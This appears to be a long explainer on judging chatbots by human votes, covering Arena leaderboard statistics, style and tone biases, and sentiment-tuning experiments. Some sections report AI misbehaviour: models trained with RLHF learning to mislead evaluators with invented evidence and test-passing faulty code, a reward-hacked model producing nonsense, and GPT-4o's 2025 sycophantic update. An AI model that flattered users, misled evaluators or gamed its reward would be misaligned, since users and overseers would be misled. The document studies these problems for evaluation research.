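| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1,527 ±10 | 4,255 | – |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 1,520 ±5 | 28,856 | 51.0% |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | 1,512 ±8 | 5,611 | 52.2% |
| 4 | Muse Wonder (Max) | 1,512 ±6 | 17,102 | 52.2% |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | 1,501 ±4 | 64,030 | 53.7% |

On 100 prompts, with ties split, the leader would beat the tenth-placed model by about 54 to 46. Few users would notice that difference in a week's work. Arena also recommends MiMo-V2.6-Pro as near the frontier at a tenth of the price. Its score of 1,481 implies a 43% win rate against the leader, which a buyer with a large bill may well accept.

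The second model could be slightly better than the leader, because the 7-point gap between them is smaller than its margin of error. If the margins are 95% intervals and the errors in two scores are independent, the margin on the gap is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins. For the top two models, that is $\sqrt{10^2 + 5^2} \approx 11$ points. The gap between the leader and the tenth model is 26 ± 11 points, so the leader is almost certainly ahead, by somewhere between 15 and 37 points.

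IT之家 treats scores within the error range as tied. Checking whether two intervals overlap can miss a real difference. The intervals for Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder overlap between 1,515 and 1,518, but the gap between their scores is 8 points with a margin of error of 7.8, so the interval for the gap just excludes zero.

### Closely related models

A leaderboard's predictions are only as good as the assumption of one strength per model. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested it on 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. They suspected that it would fail for close relatives, such as two versions of the same model, and gave each kind of pair a multiplier $k$:

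$$\ln\frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = k\,(s_A - s_B)$$

Unrelated models have $k = 1$ by definition. If one strength per model were enough, related models would also have $k = 1$. The researchers labelled every pair before looking at any votes.

| Relation | $k$, ties dropped | $k$, ties as half wins |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.19 |
| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 | 1.10 |
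| Same lab, different generation | 1.12 | 1.06 |

At $k = 1.37$, a predicted win rate of 55% becomes 57%, and 70% becomes 76%. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive battles with the smaller Llama 3 8B, but the win rate predicted from their results against shared opponents was only 60.3%.

One explanation is that relatives do well and badly on the same prompts. Suppose a voter's impression of an answer is the model's strength plus some random variation. If two models' variations have a correlation $\rho$, part of the variation cancels when a voter compares them, and the better model wins more consistently. When unrelated models have no such correlation, the multiplier is approximately

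$$k = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - \rho}}$$

so 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of 0.47. The votes fit this account, but they cannot rule out others. Voters might, for instance, differ in their taste for some quality that siblings share.

The right-hand column matters for reading Arena because it uses Arena's method of counting ties. Voters call more ties between two versions of a model (44% of votes) than between unrelated models (35%), and those ties bring the predicted and actual win rates closer together. The effect was less certain in a newer set of votes from 2025. All three multipliers were again above 1, but the set was too small to establish each one separately.

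Relatedness between models doesn't make much difference to the order of the leaderboard. About 89% of the votes were between unrelated models, and correcting for relatives moved models by 2.2 points on average and none by more than 8. It matters more to a developer measuring how much a new version has improved on the last one. In the researchers' simulations, about 260 direct votes between the two versions gave the win rate to within 3 points. Votes against other opponents left an error of 2.5 points, however many there were.

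### Luce's axiom

The product rule for pairs is part of a broader axiom, published by the psychologist R. Duncan Luce in 1959, that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are present. The standard counterexample is a commuter who is equally likely to drive or take a red bus. If the city adds an otherwise identical blue bus, the axiom predicts that the commuter will use each option for a third of trips. The commuter would more likely still drive half the time and split the other trips between the buses. The odds of car against red bus would then change from 1:1 to 2:1, contrary to the axiom.

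Arena shows only two answers at a time, so its votes cannot test Luce's axiom in this form. Bakshi and colleagues instead had four language models judge answers to 200 Arena prompts. The judges chose among three answers: one from model A, one from an unrelated model T, and a third from either a near-copy of A or an unrelated model about as strong as the near-copy. If the axiom held, the odds of choosing T over A would be the same in both cases. They were about 10% higher with the near-copy present, so the near-copy had taken its votes mostly from A.

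The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. When the researchers compared odds within each prompt, the average shift fell to about 3%, with an interval that included zero, and only two of the four judges showed a clear effect. Part of the overall shift may have arisen because sibling models do well on the same prompts. The researchers also looked for the shift in human ratings from PRISM, whose participants rated up to four replies at once, and it was clear for only one pair of versions, Claude 2.0 and 2.1. Human votes clearly show that a single strength score per model doesn't describe related models accurately, but there is little human evidence yet on what happens when a near-copy is added to the choices.

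### Opponents and prompts

If every model had a single strength, its score would not depend on which opponents it met. More battles would make the score more precise without systematically raising or lowering it. If a model's strength varies from battle to battle, its score is an average over whatever battles took place.

In a simple example, two models, A and B, play only against C and D, which are evenly matched and have fixed scores. A beats C 70% of the time and D 50% of the time, while B beats each of them 60% of the time. If A and B meet both opponents equally often, they get the same score. If three quarters of their battles are against C, A wins 65% and leads B by 37 points. With the same models but three quarters of the battles against D, A wins 55% and trails B by about 36 points.

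The mix of prompts has the same effect, and probably a larger one. When Arena counts only prompts about software and IT, Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over the next model shrinks from 7 points to 1. On a separate ranking for front-end web development, IT之家 lists Claude Fable 5.2 first and Gemini 4 Carbon fourth, 53 points behind. On the text ranking, Gemini is 25 points ahead of Fable, though the Fable entry there uses a different reasoning setting. An overall score therefore depends on how many visitors asked about code.

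Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records several decisions that alter these mixes. In July 2025 the site began to give battles less weight the more often they appear, so that heavily sampled models would not dominate the fit. It also strengthened its filter for repeated prompts, which limits the number of copies of the most common ones and removes around 10% of votes. In May 2026 it began counting votes from blind battles that it had been creating from a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats. These battles had longer and harder prompts, with more coding. Their voters tended to favour the answer on the left, as well as models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies in the chat. Arena added terms to the Bradley-Terry fit to adjust for both tendencies, much as it does for the length and formatting of answers. Any of these changes can move a model's score when the model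 itself has not changed, so readers should compare models within one edition of the ranking.

### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang and colleagues asked how few votes someone would have to delete to change which model ranks first. They used a public set of 57,477 Arena votes. Testing the removal of every pair of votes would have meant refitting the leaderboard about 1.65 billion times, so they used an approximation.

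The researchers first fitted the scores to all the votes and took the models on either side of a rank boundary, starting with the closest pair. For each vote, they used calculus to estimate how much the gap between those two models would change if the vote counted slightly less. They then deleted the votes with the largest estimated effect and refitted the leaderboard exactly, so any reversal they report is real. A small set of decisive votes may still exist even if the search finds no reversal.

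Deleting two votes, or 0.003% of the votes, swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In those two votes, the second-placed version lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have an unusually large effect because a vote's influence on a score grows with the difference between the result and the prediction. That difference is 0.5 for a loss to an equal opponent and 0.9 for a loss in a battle that the model had a 90% chance of winning.

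Even so, for a model with 7,000 votes, deleting one such loss would raise the score by only about a tenth of a point, so two deletions can change the order only if the models' scores were already nearly equal. Much of the alarm about the 0.003% therefore comes from treating first and second place as different results when the votes could not show which model was better.

Comparison with other data supports this reading. Among 109,892 NBA games, removing 17 (0.015%) changed the top team. In MT-bench, a small test with 80 prepared questions and expert annotators, changing the top model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. The questions and experts may have made MT-bench more robust, as Huang and colleagues suggest, but it also had only six models, and a ranking with wide gaps would be hard to overturn with any kind of annotator.

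Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, used the same Arena votes and had to delete five votes, or reverse three, to change the leader. Their search evidently missed the smaller set, so counts like these are upper limits. They also tried a stricter test, in which the lower model had to overtake by more than the error margins. This took 13 times as many changes on average across their datasets. Random changes barely moved the overall order, so a few careless voters are not a serious threat to it, but Fleisig and colleagues show that strategic votes can move models up the rankings.

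### Llama 4 and "The Leaderboard Illusion"

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised an Arena score of 1,417, which put it in second place. That score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, which the public could not download. LMArena, as the site was then called, said that Meta should have made this clearer and had not interpreted the site's policy as LMArena expected. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when it was added. By November 2026 it had fallen to 260th, mostly because newer models had joined the ranking.

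Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem went well beyond one model. They found that some companies could test many versions privately on Arena and publish only the best score. Meta had tested 27 versions before the Llama 4 release. They also found that Arena sampled models unequally, and estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) had received about 30% between them. They objected, too, that the site had quietly retired many models, whose scores therefore rest on old prompts and opponents.

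Private testing can inflate a score by luck alone. Suppose a developer submits 27 equally good versions and each gets 3,000 decisive votes against opponents of similar strength. The standard error of each score is about 6 points, and the luckiest of the 27 will on average score about 13 points too high. In the November 2026 ranking, 13 extra points would lift the tenth-placed model to third. If the versions differ in quality, the developer also finds out which one voters like best, and that part of the gain is real if the developer releases the version it tested.

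Extra data also helps because a developer who has seen what Arena's visitors ask can train for it. Singh, Nan and colleagues reported that training on Arena data could more than double a model's win rate on ArenaHard, an automatic test built from Arena prompts. ArenaHard uses a model as the judge, so the result does not show how much human votes would change.

LMArena replied that the paper contained factual errors. It invited all developers to submit more models and argued that a company that submits fewer tests than a rival has not been treated unfairly. This answers the charge of favouritism better than the statistical criticism, since the best of 27 scores is inflated even if every developer could submit 27. A small laboratory may also be unable to afford so many versions.

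Fresh votes correct for the luck. Since September 2025, Arena has marked the score of a model it tested anonymously as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the public release. The new votes would not undo any advantage from training on Arena's prompts, because they come from the same site and the same kinds of requests. A model with that advantage may really be better for Arena's visitors but still disappoint a company whose staff ask for different things.

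## Checking whether votes reward length, formatting, confidence or flattery

Voters may choose an answer because it is better, or because it is longer, neater, more confident or more flattering. An evaluator can start by sorting the comparisons by the difference in length between the two answers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) does this for a leaderboard based on votes by users of Scale's chat application. Answers 2,000 tokens shorter than the alternative won 20% of the time, while answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67%.

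Those figures don't show that people like length for its own sake, because longer answers will also win if better models tend to write more. To separate the effect of length from that of model quality, an evaluator has to check how results between the same two models change with answer length.

### Adding presentation to the Bradley-Terry model

The usual method comes from LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). LMSYS was the research group behind Chatbot Arena, and it added terms for presentation to Arena's Bradley-Terry model, much as Stiennon and colleagues had done for the length of summaries:

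$$\ln\frac{P(a \text{ wins})}{P(b \text{ wins})} = s_A - s_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \dots$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the strengths of the two models. Each $z$ is the difference between the two answers in one feature, and $\gamma$ is the weight of that feature. LMSYS used four features: the number of tokens, headings, bold passages and lists. It divided each difference by the total for the two answers:

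$$z = \frac{f_a - f_b}{f_a + f_b}$$

Twenty extra tokens therefore count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 (0.02). LMSYS then rescaled each feature so that its weight corresponds to a difference of one standard deviation.

The software fits the strengths and weights at the same time. If A beats B more often on prompts where A's answer is unusually long, length gets a positive weight. A model that always writes long answers then loses the part of its score that the fit attributes to length.

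In Arena's 2024 votes, length had a weight of 0.249. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival had $e^{0.249} = 1.28$ times the odds of winning, which raises an even chance to 56% and equals about 43 points on Arena's scale. Lists, headings and bold text had weights of only 0.02 to 0.03. When LMSYS left length out, the weight for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, because long answers tend to contain more lists.

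Suppose model A beats model B 60% of the time and its answers are typically one standard deviation longer. The log-odds of 60% are 0.405. Subtracting 0.249 for the extra length leaves 0.156, which is an adjusted win rate of 54%. This is the expected result when both answers happen to be the same length. It doesn't predict the result if A's developer shortened its answers, because the cuts might remove the parts that voters liked.

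Longer answers may also win because they are better. If A answers all three parts of a question and B answers only two, voters may choose A for completeness, but the regression doesn't measure completeness, so it attributes the preference to length. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. Adjusting for length then removes real quality from A's score. Conversely, the effect of any feature the evaluator hasn't measured, such as a confident tone, stays in the score.

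The adjustment moved GPT-4o-mini, a small model whose high rank had puzzled many users, from sixth place to eleventh, and Grok-2-mini from sixth to eighteenth. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from sixth to fourth and Claude 3 Opus from sixteenth to tenth, while the top-ranked model stayed the same.

The choice of features to adjust for can matter as much as the method. Scale AI included loading time and found that users favoured slower answers, perhaps because they took the wait as a sign of careful thought. Adjusting for loading time alone moved the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons before answering from second place to seventh. But reasoning takes time, so if it improved the answers, this adjustment would penalise the model for reasoning that helped.

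### Tone, and what Arena does now

In April 2025 Arena added the number of emoji and the tone of each answer to the regression. A Gemini model sorted the answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, which Arena attributed to visitors who ask a chatbot to insult them. These win rates don't account for which models wrote the cheerful answers. The adjusted ranking does, and in it Grok 3 and the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, while Claude 3.7 rose.

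Arena still adjusts for style, but in August 2025 it made the standard Bradley-Terry model, without style adjustment, the default for its search leaderboard because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. This implies that adjusted scores were already the default on its other text-based rankings.

### Compar:IA

The French government runs Compar:IA, a site much like Arena. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied 137,293 decisive votes on conversations in French. They measured only the text on the screen when the person voted, because 11% of the conversations continued afterwards.

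Their main analysis of formatting used 137,113 votes on 116 models. They then added length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure, using the 127,092 votes that had all the measurements. For each feature, the table shows how much the odds of winning rise when an answer exceeds its rival by one standard deviation, after adjusting for the strengths of the two models.

| Feature | On its own | With other formatting | With length and language too |
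|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | – | – | +16.8% |

An 11% rise in the odds would turn an even contest into 52.6 to 47.4. Most of the estimates shrink as the researchers add features, because long answers also tend to contain headings, lists and bold text. The data can't show how much each feature contributes by itself.

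Vocabulary variety is the share of different words in each 50-word stretch, averaged over the whole answer. It barely correlates with length, and the result held when the researchers used another measure or left out capitalised words. But answers full of specific terms also score highly, so voters may have been rewarding detailed content. Readability and average sentence length made no clear difference.

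Length mattered much more among short answers. A length advantage of one standard deviation was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning the vote when answers were shorter than the median, and 6.3% higher odds when they were longer. Part of this contrast arises because Zilinskas and colleagues measured length differences in tokens, and 200 extra tokens lengthen a short answer proportionally more than a long one. The contrast also fits the idea that people want a complete answer and care little about length beyond that.

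Voters also seemed to reward formatting where it was useful. In an exploratory analysis by type of task, code blocks were associated with 13% higher odds of winning on coding requests and 6% lower odds on writing requests. Bold text was associated with 39% higher odds on requests for advice but had no clear effect on translations. These figures are rough because the researchers sorted the prompts by keywords and could not classify about a third of them.

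Bold text had less influence on votes after longer conversations. In the full model, it was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning when people voted after one question and 3.1% higher odds when they voted after several. The association for vocabulary variety changed little, from 16.2% to 13.7%. People who have seen a model follow instructions and respond to corrections may rely less on layout. But people also choose whether to continue a conversation, so the two groups of votes may differ in other ways.

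### Did adjustment make the ranking more accurate?

Adjusting for formatting alone moved mistral-large-2512 from third place to twenty-fourth and gpt-5.3 from forty-fifth to twenty-seventh. Adjusting for all the features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. The largest fall was 48 places, for gpt-oss-120b, and the largest rise was 43, for gpt-5.3.

The effect was even more striking on Compar:IA's public leaderboard, which adjusts for length and formatting by default. In July 2026, switching the adjustment on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th. Many people would find the adjusted order more believable because of what they already thought of the models. For a check that doesn't rely on those opinions, Zilinskas and colleagues also compared the rankings with seven benchmarks that don't depend on votes. A rank correlation of 1 means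 two rankings have the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Benchmark | Models compared | Raw ranking | Adjusted for formatting | Fully adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (many tests combined) | 38 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 32 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 13 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
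| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 10 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 10 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.54 |

Adjusting for formatting lowered all seven correlations, and the full adjustment lowered six. If presentation had merely been hiding the models' real abilities, adjustment should have raised them. Each difference could be due to chance, though, and the seven results overlap because many of the same models appear in several rows. The test also leaves out the models that moved most on the public leaderboard, because the Epoch index had no matching scores for GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium 2508.

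One possible reason is that capable models also present their answers well. Models that used more bold text, lists and headings tended to have higher raw ratings, with a correlation of 0.60. This is consistent with adjustment removing some quality along with any bias, but it can't confirm it because the ratings come from the same votes. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side. A large difference between the two is a reason to read a model's answers before deciding which ranking to believe.

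### Changing one property on purpose

An experiment can show whether presentation changes votes. The evaluator copies an answer, removes the headings and bold text but keeps the words the same, then shows each voter one of the two versions, chosen at random, against the same rival answer. If the formatted version wins more often than chance would explain, formatting caused the difference. Detecting a shift of five percentage points takes about 1,600 decisive votes on each version. Showing the two versions side by side would need fewer votes, but it would exaggerate the effect because voters would have only formatting to judge.

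Confidence is harder to isolate, because a more confident answer usually has different wording. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo told language models to answer either assertively or cautiously. Crowdworkers looked for errors in the answers, and the researchers compared the crowdworkers' findings with their own more careful checks. The crowdworkers were more likely to overlook factual errors in assertive answers. Asking annotators to mark errors as well as preferences therefore does not protect against this bias, since confident wording affects both.

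*Style Over Substance*, by Wu and Aji, tested how crowdworkers, experts and language models judge answers with deliberate flaws. Answers containing factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Short answers and grammatical mistakes are easy to spot, but finding a false statement takes knowledge or time.

*Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in real votes. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo label 29 properties in pairs of answers from about 5,200 Arena votes, then estimated how much each property affected the result. With everything else equal, an answer won 63% of the time if it had fewer severe errors than its rival, 52% if it had fewer moderate errors and 49% if it had fewer minor errors, so voters barely reacted to moderate or minor errors. The researchers agreed with 85% of GPT-4 Turbo's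 error labels in a sample they checked. It will have missed or invented some errors, which probably makes voters look less attentive than they were.

When the user had expressed an opinion, voters favoured support for that opinion more than any other property. Admitting limits was among the three least popular properties in all nine main prompt groups that Li and colleagues present. A chatbot that admits its limits is often declining to answer, so voters may have disliked the lack of an answer rather than the honesty about uncertainty.

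Training on human feedback can strengthen these effects. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after such training on tasks with known correct answers. Evaluators had three to ten minutes to judge each answer. They accepted the models' wrong answers more often after the training, by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 points on programming tasks. The models had become more convincing but no more accurate. Some supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and some wrote faulty programs that passed the tests the evaluators had thought of.

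More time would probably have helped those evaluators, but most people who vote on chatbot answers spend less than ten minutes on each. Whoever runs the evaluation can measure the problem by including some prompts with known answers and counting how often a wrong answer wins. If wrong answers win more often for a new version of a model than for the previous one, part of the new version's margin may come from persuasion.

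### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had changed the training in several ways, including adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. The company's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

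Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small share of users. Such tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two side-by-side answers people choose, and how much they use the product. The results suggested that users liked the model, and OpenAI's automatic tests of its behaviour also generally looked good. OpenAI published no figures for any of these tests.

Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for it, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company went with the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, which it later described as "the wrong call".

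By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the model's system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Users liked some of the wrong things about the model, so a larger user test would have measured their approval more precisely but would not have caught the fault. A single vote also would not have captured the harm of flattery that goes on for weeks. In a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

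OpenAI also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users try new models earlier and comment on them. Problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release even when user tests looked good.

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines "social sycophancy" as excessive protection of a user's self-image. A chatbot that tells a user they were right to quit their job in anger may have said nothing a fact-checker could mark as false. Testing for this kind of flattery therefore takes more than a list of false statements that a model should refuse to accept.

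### When voters are entitled to their taste

Users may reasonably prefer one style to another. Arena wrote in July 2026 that "rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do", since a chatbot has to communicate well. Research on teaching supports this. Zilinskas and colleagues cite an analysis of 103 studies, with 12,201 participants, in which headings, emphasis and similar cues on average helped people remember and apply what they had read. A developer who wants to know which model its customers will enjoy using should report the unadjusted margin, because customers will see the formatting too.

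The argument works for qualities that voters can see and would still want if someone pointed them out. Someone who likes bullet points will probably still like them after learning that they influenced the vote. But a voter who chose a confident answer and then learned it was wrong would usually want to take the vote back.

For that reason, Arena now offers a separate ranking that includes factual accuracy. Arena randomly samples battles, extracts the claims that can be checked on the web and has AI search agents estimate how likely each claim is to be true. The answer with the higher average likelihood wins on accuracy. An answer with no checkable claims ties with one whose claims are true overall and beats one whose claims are false. Arena then combines these results with the votes, giving accuracy a weight of 25%.

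Arena had checked more than two million claims by the launch, and about 87% of those in ordinary chats were true. Models that people preferred were only slightly more accurate. As the weight on accuracy increased, scores for OpenAI's models and Grok generally rose or held steady, while those for Claude and Gemini held steady or fell. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 dropped sharply.

This ranking averages over claims, so an answer with nine true statements and one dangerous error ranks above an answer with four true statements and one trivial slip. A short answer can also beat a more useful one by saying less. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) concedes that most people would choose an informative answer that is 90% true over a nearly empty one that is entirely true, and gives this as a reason for keeping most of the weight on votes.

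## Comparing human preference with a sentiment classifier

A sentiment classifier is most likely to be able to replace annotators when they judge only how positive a text is. Ziegler and colleagues tested this case with the GPT-2 models that continued passages from books. Their annotators still preferred the model trained on human choices to the one trained on a classifier's scores, by 77% to 23%. The gap has several possible causes, and the experiment does not show which are responsible.

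### Two sources of training

One model was trained on 5,000 choices by Scale AI's annotators. For each choice, an annotator saw four continuations of a book excerpt and picked the most "positive and happy". Their instructions were to consider the mood of the characters, the narrator and the events, and to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative, even if its attitude was positive. The annotators also had about 50 examples that the researchers had judged.

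The other model was trained with rewards from the Amazon-review classifier, which Ziegler and colleagues had built to simulate annotators while testing their training method. The reward $r(x,y)$ for a continuation $y$ of an excerpt $x$ was the classifier's log-odds that the two together were a positive review. Raising that probability from 99% to 99.9% adds about as much reward as raising it from 50% to 91%, so training keeps rewarding the model for making cheerful text more emphatic.

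### The KL penalty

When the researchers trained a model on this reward alone, it wrote the same nonsense after every excerpt they published, ending in "easily easily easily!" The classifier gave such text an average score of about 8, or 99.97% positive.

To prevent this, they subtracted a penalty for departing from the original model:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

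Here $\rho$ is the probability that the original model would write the continuation, $\pi$ is the probability that the tuned model would, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. If the tuned model is ten times as likely to write a continuation as the original model is, that continuation loses $2.3\beta$ points. The average of $\log(\pi/\rho)$ over the tuned model's outputs is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measured in nats. It is zero if the two models are identical.

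The tuned model that earns the most reward after the penalty has the form

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the original model is equally likely to write two continuations, and the classifier rates one 50% positive and the other 90%. The best tuned model writes the more positive one nine times as often with $\beta = 1$, and 81 times as often with $\beta = 0.5$. At $\beta = 1$, nonsense with a log-odds score of 8 has its relative weight multiplied by about 3,000, but it stays rare if the original model was a million times less likely to write it than an ordinary sentence.

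For the positive-tone task, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted $\beta$ during training to reach a divergence of 10 nats from the original model. Spread evenly over 24 tokens, this makes each token the tuned model writes about 1.5 times as probable as it would be under the original. Over a whole continuation the factor is about 22,000, so the tuned model can differ a lot from the original.

The researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, and asked annotators only about mood. The 77% therefore measures which model wrote happier text, and a reader might still have thought the other model's stories were better.

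### The votes

The 77% figure comes from comparing two continuations from each model on 1,024 excerpts. Three annotators each picked the best of the four continuations, and the majority vote decided the winner. The human-trained model won 88% of excerpts against untuned GPT-2.

The paper's introduction gives 86% instead of 88% for positive tone, probably by mistake, since 86% is the result for a separate task, vivid description. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), gives 88% for positive tone and 86% for description.

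The two results also suggest that training with the classifier helped somewhat. If preference odds multiply across comparisons, as in the Bradley-Terry model, people would have preferred the classifier-trained model to untuned GPT-2 on about 69% of excerpts. This rough estimate is consistent with the classifier capturing part of what people mean by "positive and happy".

Sampling error on the 77% is only about 2.6 points either way. The variation from retraining both models is a bigger unknown. The researchers had no estimate of it, so they left error bars off their chart of the human evaluations.

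### Why the classifier-trained model lost

Reviews and stories express happiness differently. A reviewer can praise a novel for making them cry, and a classifier trained on reviews should count that as positive. Scale's annotators, however, were judging the mood of the story. Some of the classifier-trained model's samples read like reviews. The model continues a passage about a local politician with "I love that story. You should read it again." In a scene beside two hearths, a character says "I love this whole room." This is weak evidence, because the passage about the politician already mentioned "a great story" and the paper prints only nine samples from this model.

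Training may also have exploited the classifier's errors. The classifier badly overrates some texts, such as the nonsense that scored 99.97%. The KL penalty removed the nonsense, but fluent text can also score too high. If each score is the sum of a text's real positivity and an unrelated error, and the two vary equally, then picking texts with high scores raises real positivity by only half as much as it raises the score.

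The human-trained model also exploits errors in its reward model, so exploited errors can explain the 77% only if the classifier's were more numerous or more serious. That is plausible, because the classifier was trained on reviews but scored fiction. It was also a small network with six layers, while the reward model started from the 36-layer GPT-2. Some of the gap may therefore come from network size rather than from the use of human judgments.

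The third explanation is that the final judges came from the workforce that had supplied the human-trained model's training data. OpenAI calls them "the same human labelers" in its announcement. Part of the advantage this gave the model was fair, because it had learned the rules that the judges were applying. A programming error that reversed the reward but kept the model close to natural language showed how well it could learn them. The model began writing only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening, because the reward model, unlike the Amazon classifier, had been taught to give such text the lowest scores.

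The human-trained model may also have learned the annotators' habits. A smile appears in seven of its nine published samples, in two of the nine from the classifier-trained model, and in none from untuned GPT-2. Annotators in a hurry might look for a smile because it is an easy sign of happiness to spot in a short text, much as some annotators judging summaries seem to have looked for copied sentences.

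In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) tested the publicly released version of the human-trained model with nine annotators of their own. They gave the model openings such as "The chicken" and "The lake". By majority vote, the annotators found the target sentiment in 6 of its 45 outputs, or 12 according to the paper's appendix. A classifier trained on film reviews labelled 35 of the 45 positive.

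The training clearly did not carry over to these conditions, but the change of judges may not have been the reason, because other things had changed too. The released model had 124 million parameters instead of 774 million, and it had learned to continue passages from novels, not two-word openings. The annotators also saw each output beside one from a rival method, which may have lowered its score.

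### An experiment to separate the explanations

Ziegler and colleagues released some of their annotators' choices, so an evaluator could compare the Amazon classifier with them without collecting new votes. The evaluator would run the classifier on the four continuations in each item and count how often its top-scoring continuation is the one the annotator picked. Random picks would match 25% of the time, and two annotators matched about 40% of the time. If the classifier also matched about 40% of the time, the difference between reviews and stories could not explain much.

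A fuller experiment would train three scorers from the same starting network, so that they are all the same size. One would learn from reviews, one from Scale's choices, and one from choices a separate group of annotators made about story passages. The evaluator would then tune GPT-2 on each scorer to divergences such as 2, 5 and 10 nats. Scale's annotators and a new group would judge the results by answering the same written question.

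| Explanation | Expected result if it is right |
|---|---|
| Reviews differ from stories | The review scorer often disagrees with people even on untuned text, and both story scorers do better |
| Training exploits errors | The scorer agrees with people on untuned text, but its scores keep rising with divergence while votes level off or fall |
| Judges favour a model trained by their own workforce | The lead of the model trained on Scale's choices shrinks with new judges |

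More than one of these could be true. With 1,024 excerpts per comparison, a fall from 77% to 70% would be well outside sampling error, so collecting enough votes would be affordable. The repeated training runs would probably cost more.

### Steering while the model writes

Other researchers steer the model's text towards a sentiment during generation, without changing the model's parameters. Two of the best-known early methods have both human and classifier scores.

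Dathathri and colleagues' method, PPLM, uses a small classifier trained on film reviews to steer GPT-2 toward a target sentiment. Before GPT-2 picks each token, PPLM calculates which small changes to the model's internal values would make that sentiment more likely, and applies them. It can also generate several outputs and keep the one that the small classifier scores highest. A separate classifier, trained on different film reviews, scored the results. Annotators saw outputs in pairs and were asked which had the target sentiment, with "both" and "neither" as possible answers.

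| Method | Target sentiment, by majority vote | Target sentiment, by classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged GPT-2 | 19.3% | 52.2% |
| Best of several outputs | 41.5% | 62.2% |
| Steered | 39.6% | 64.4% |
| Steered, best of several | 73.7% | 78.8% |

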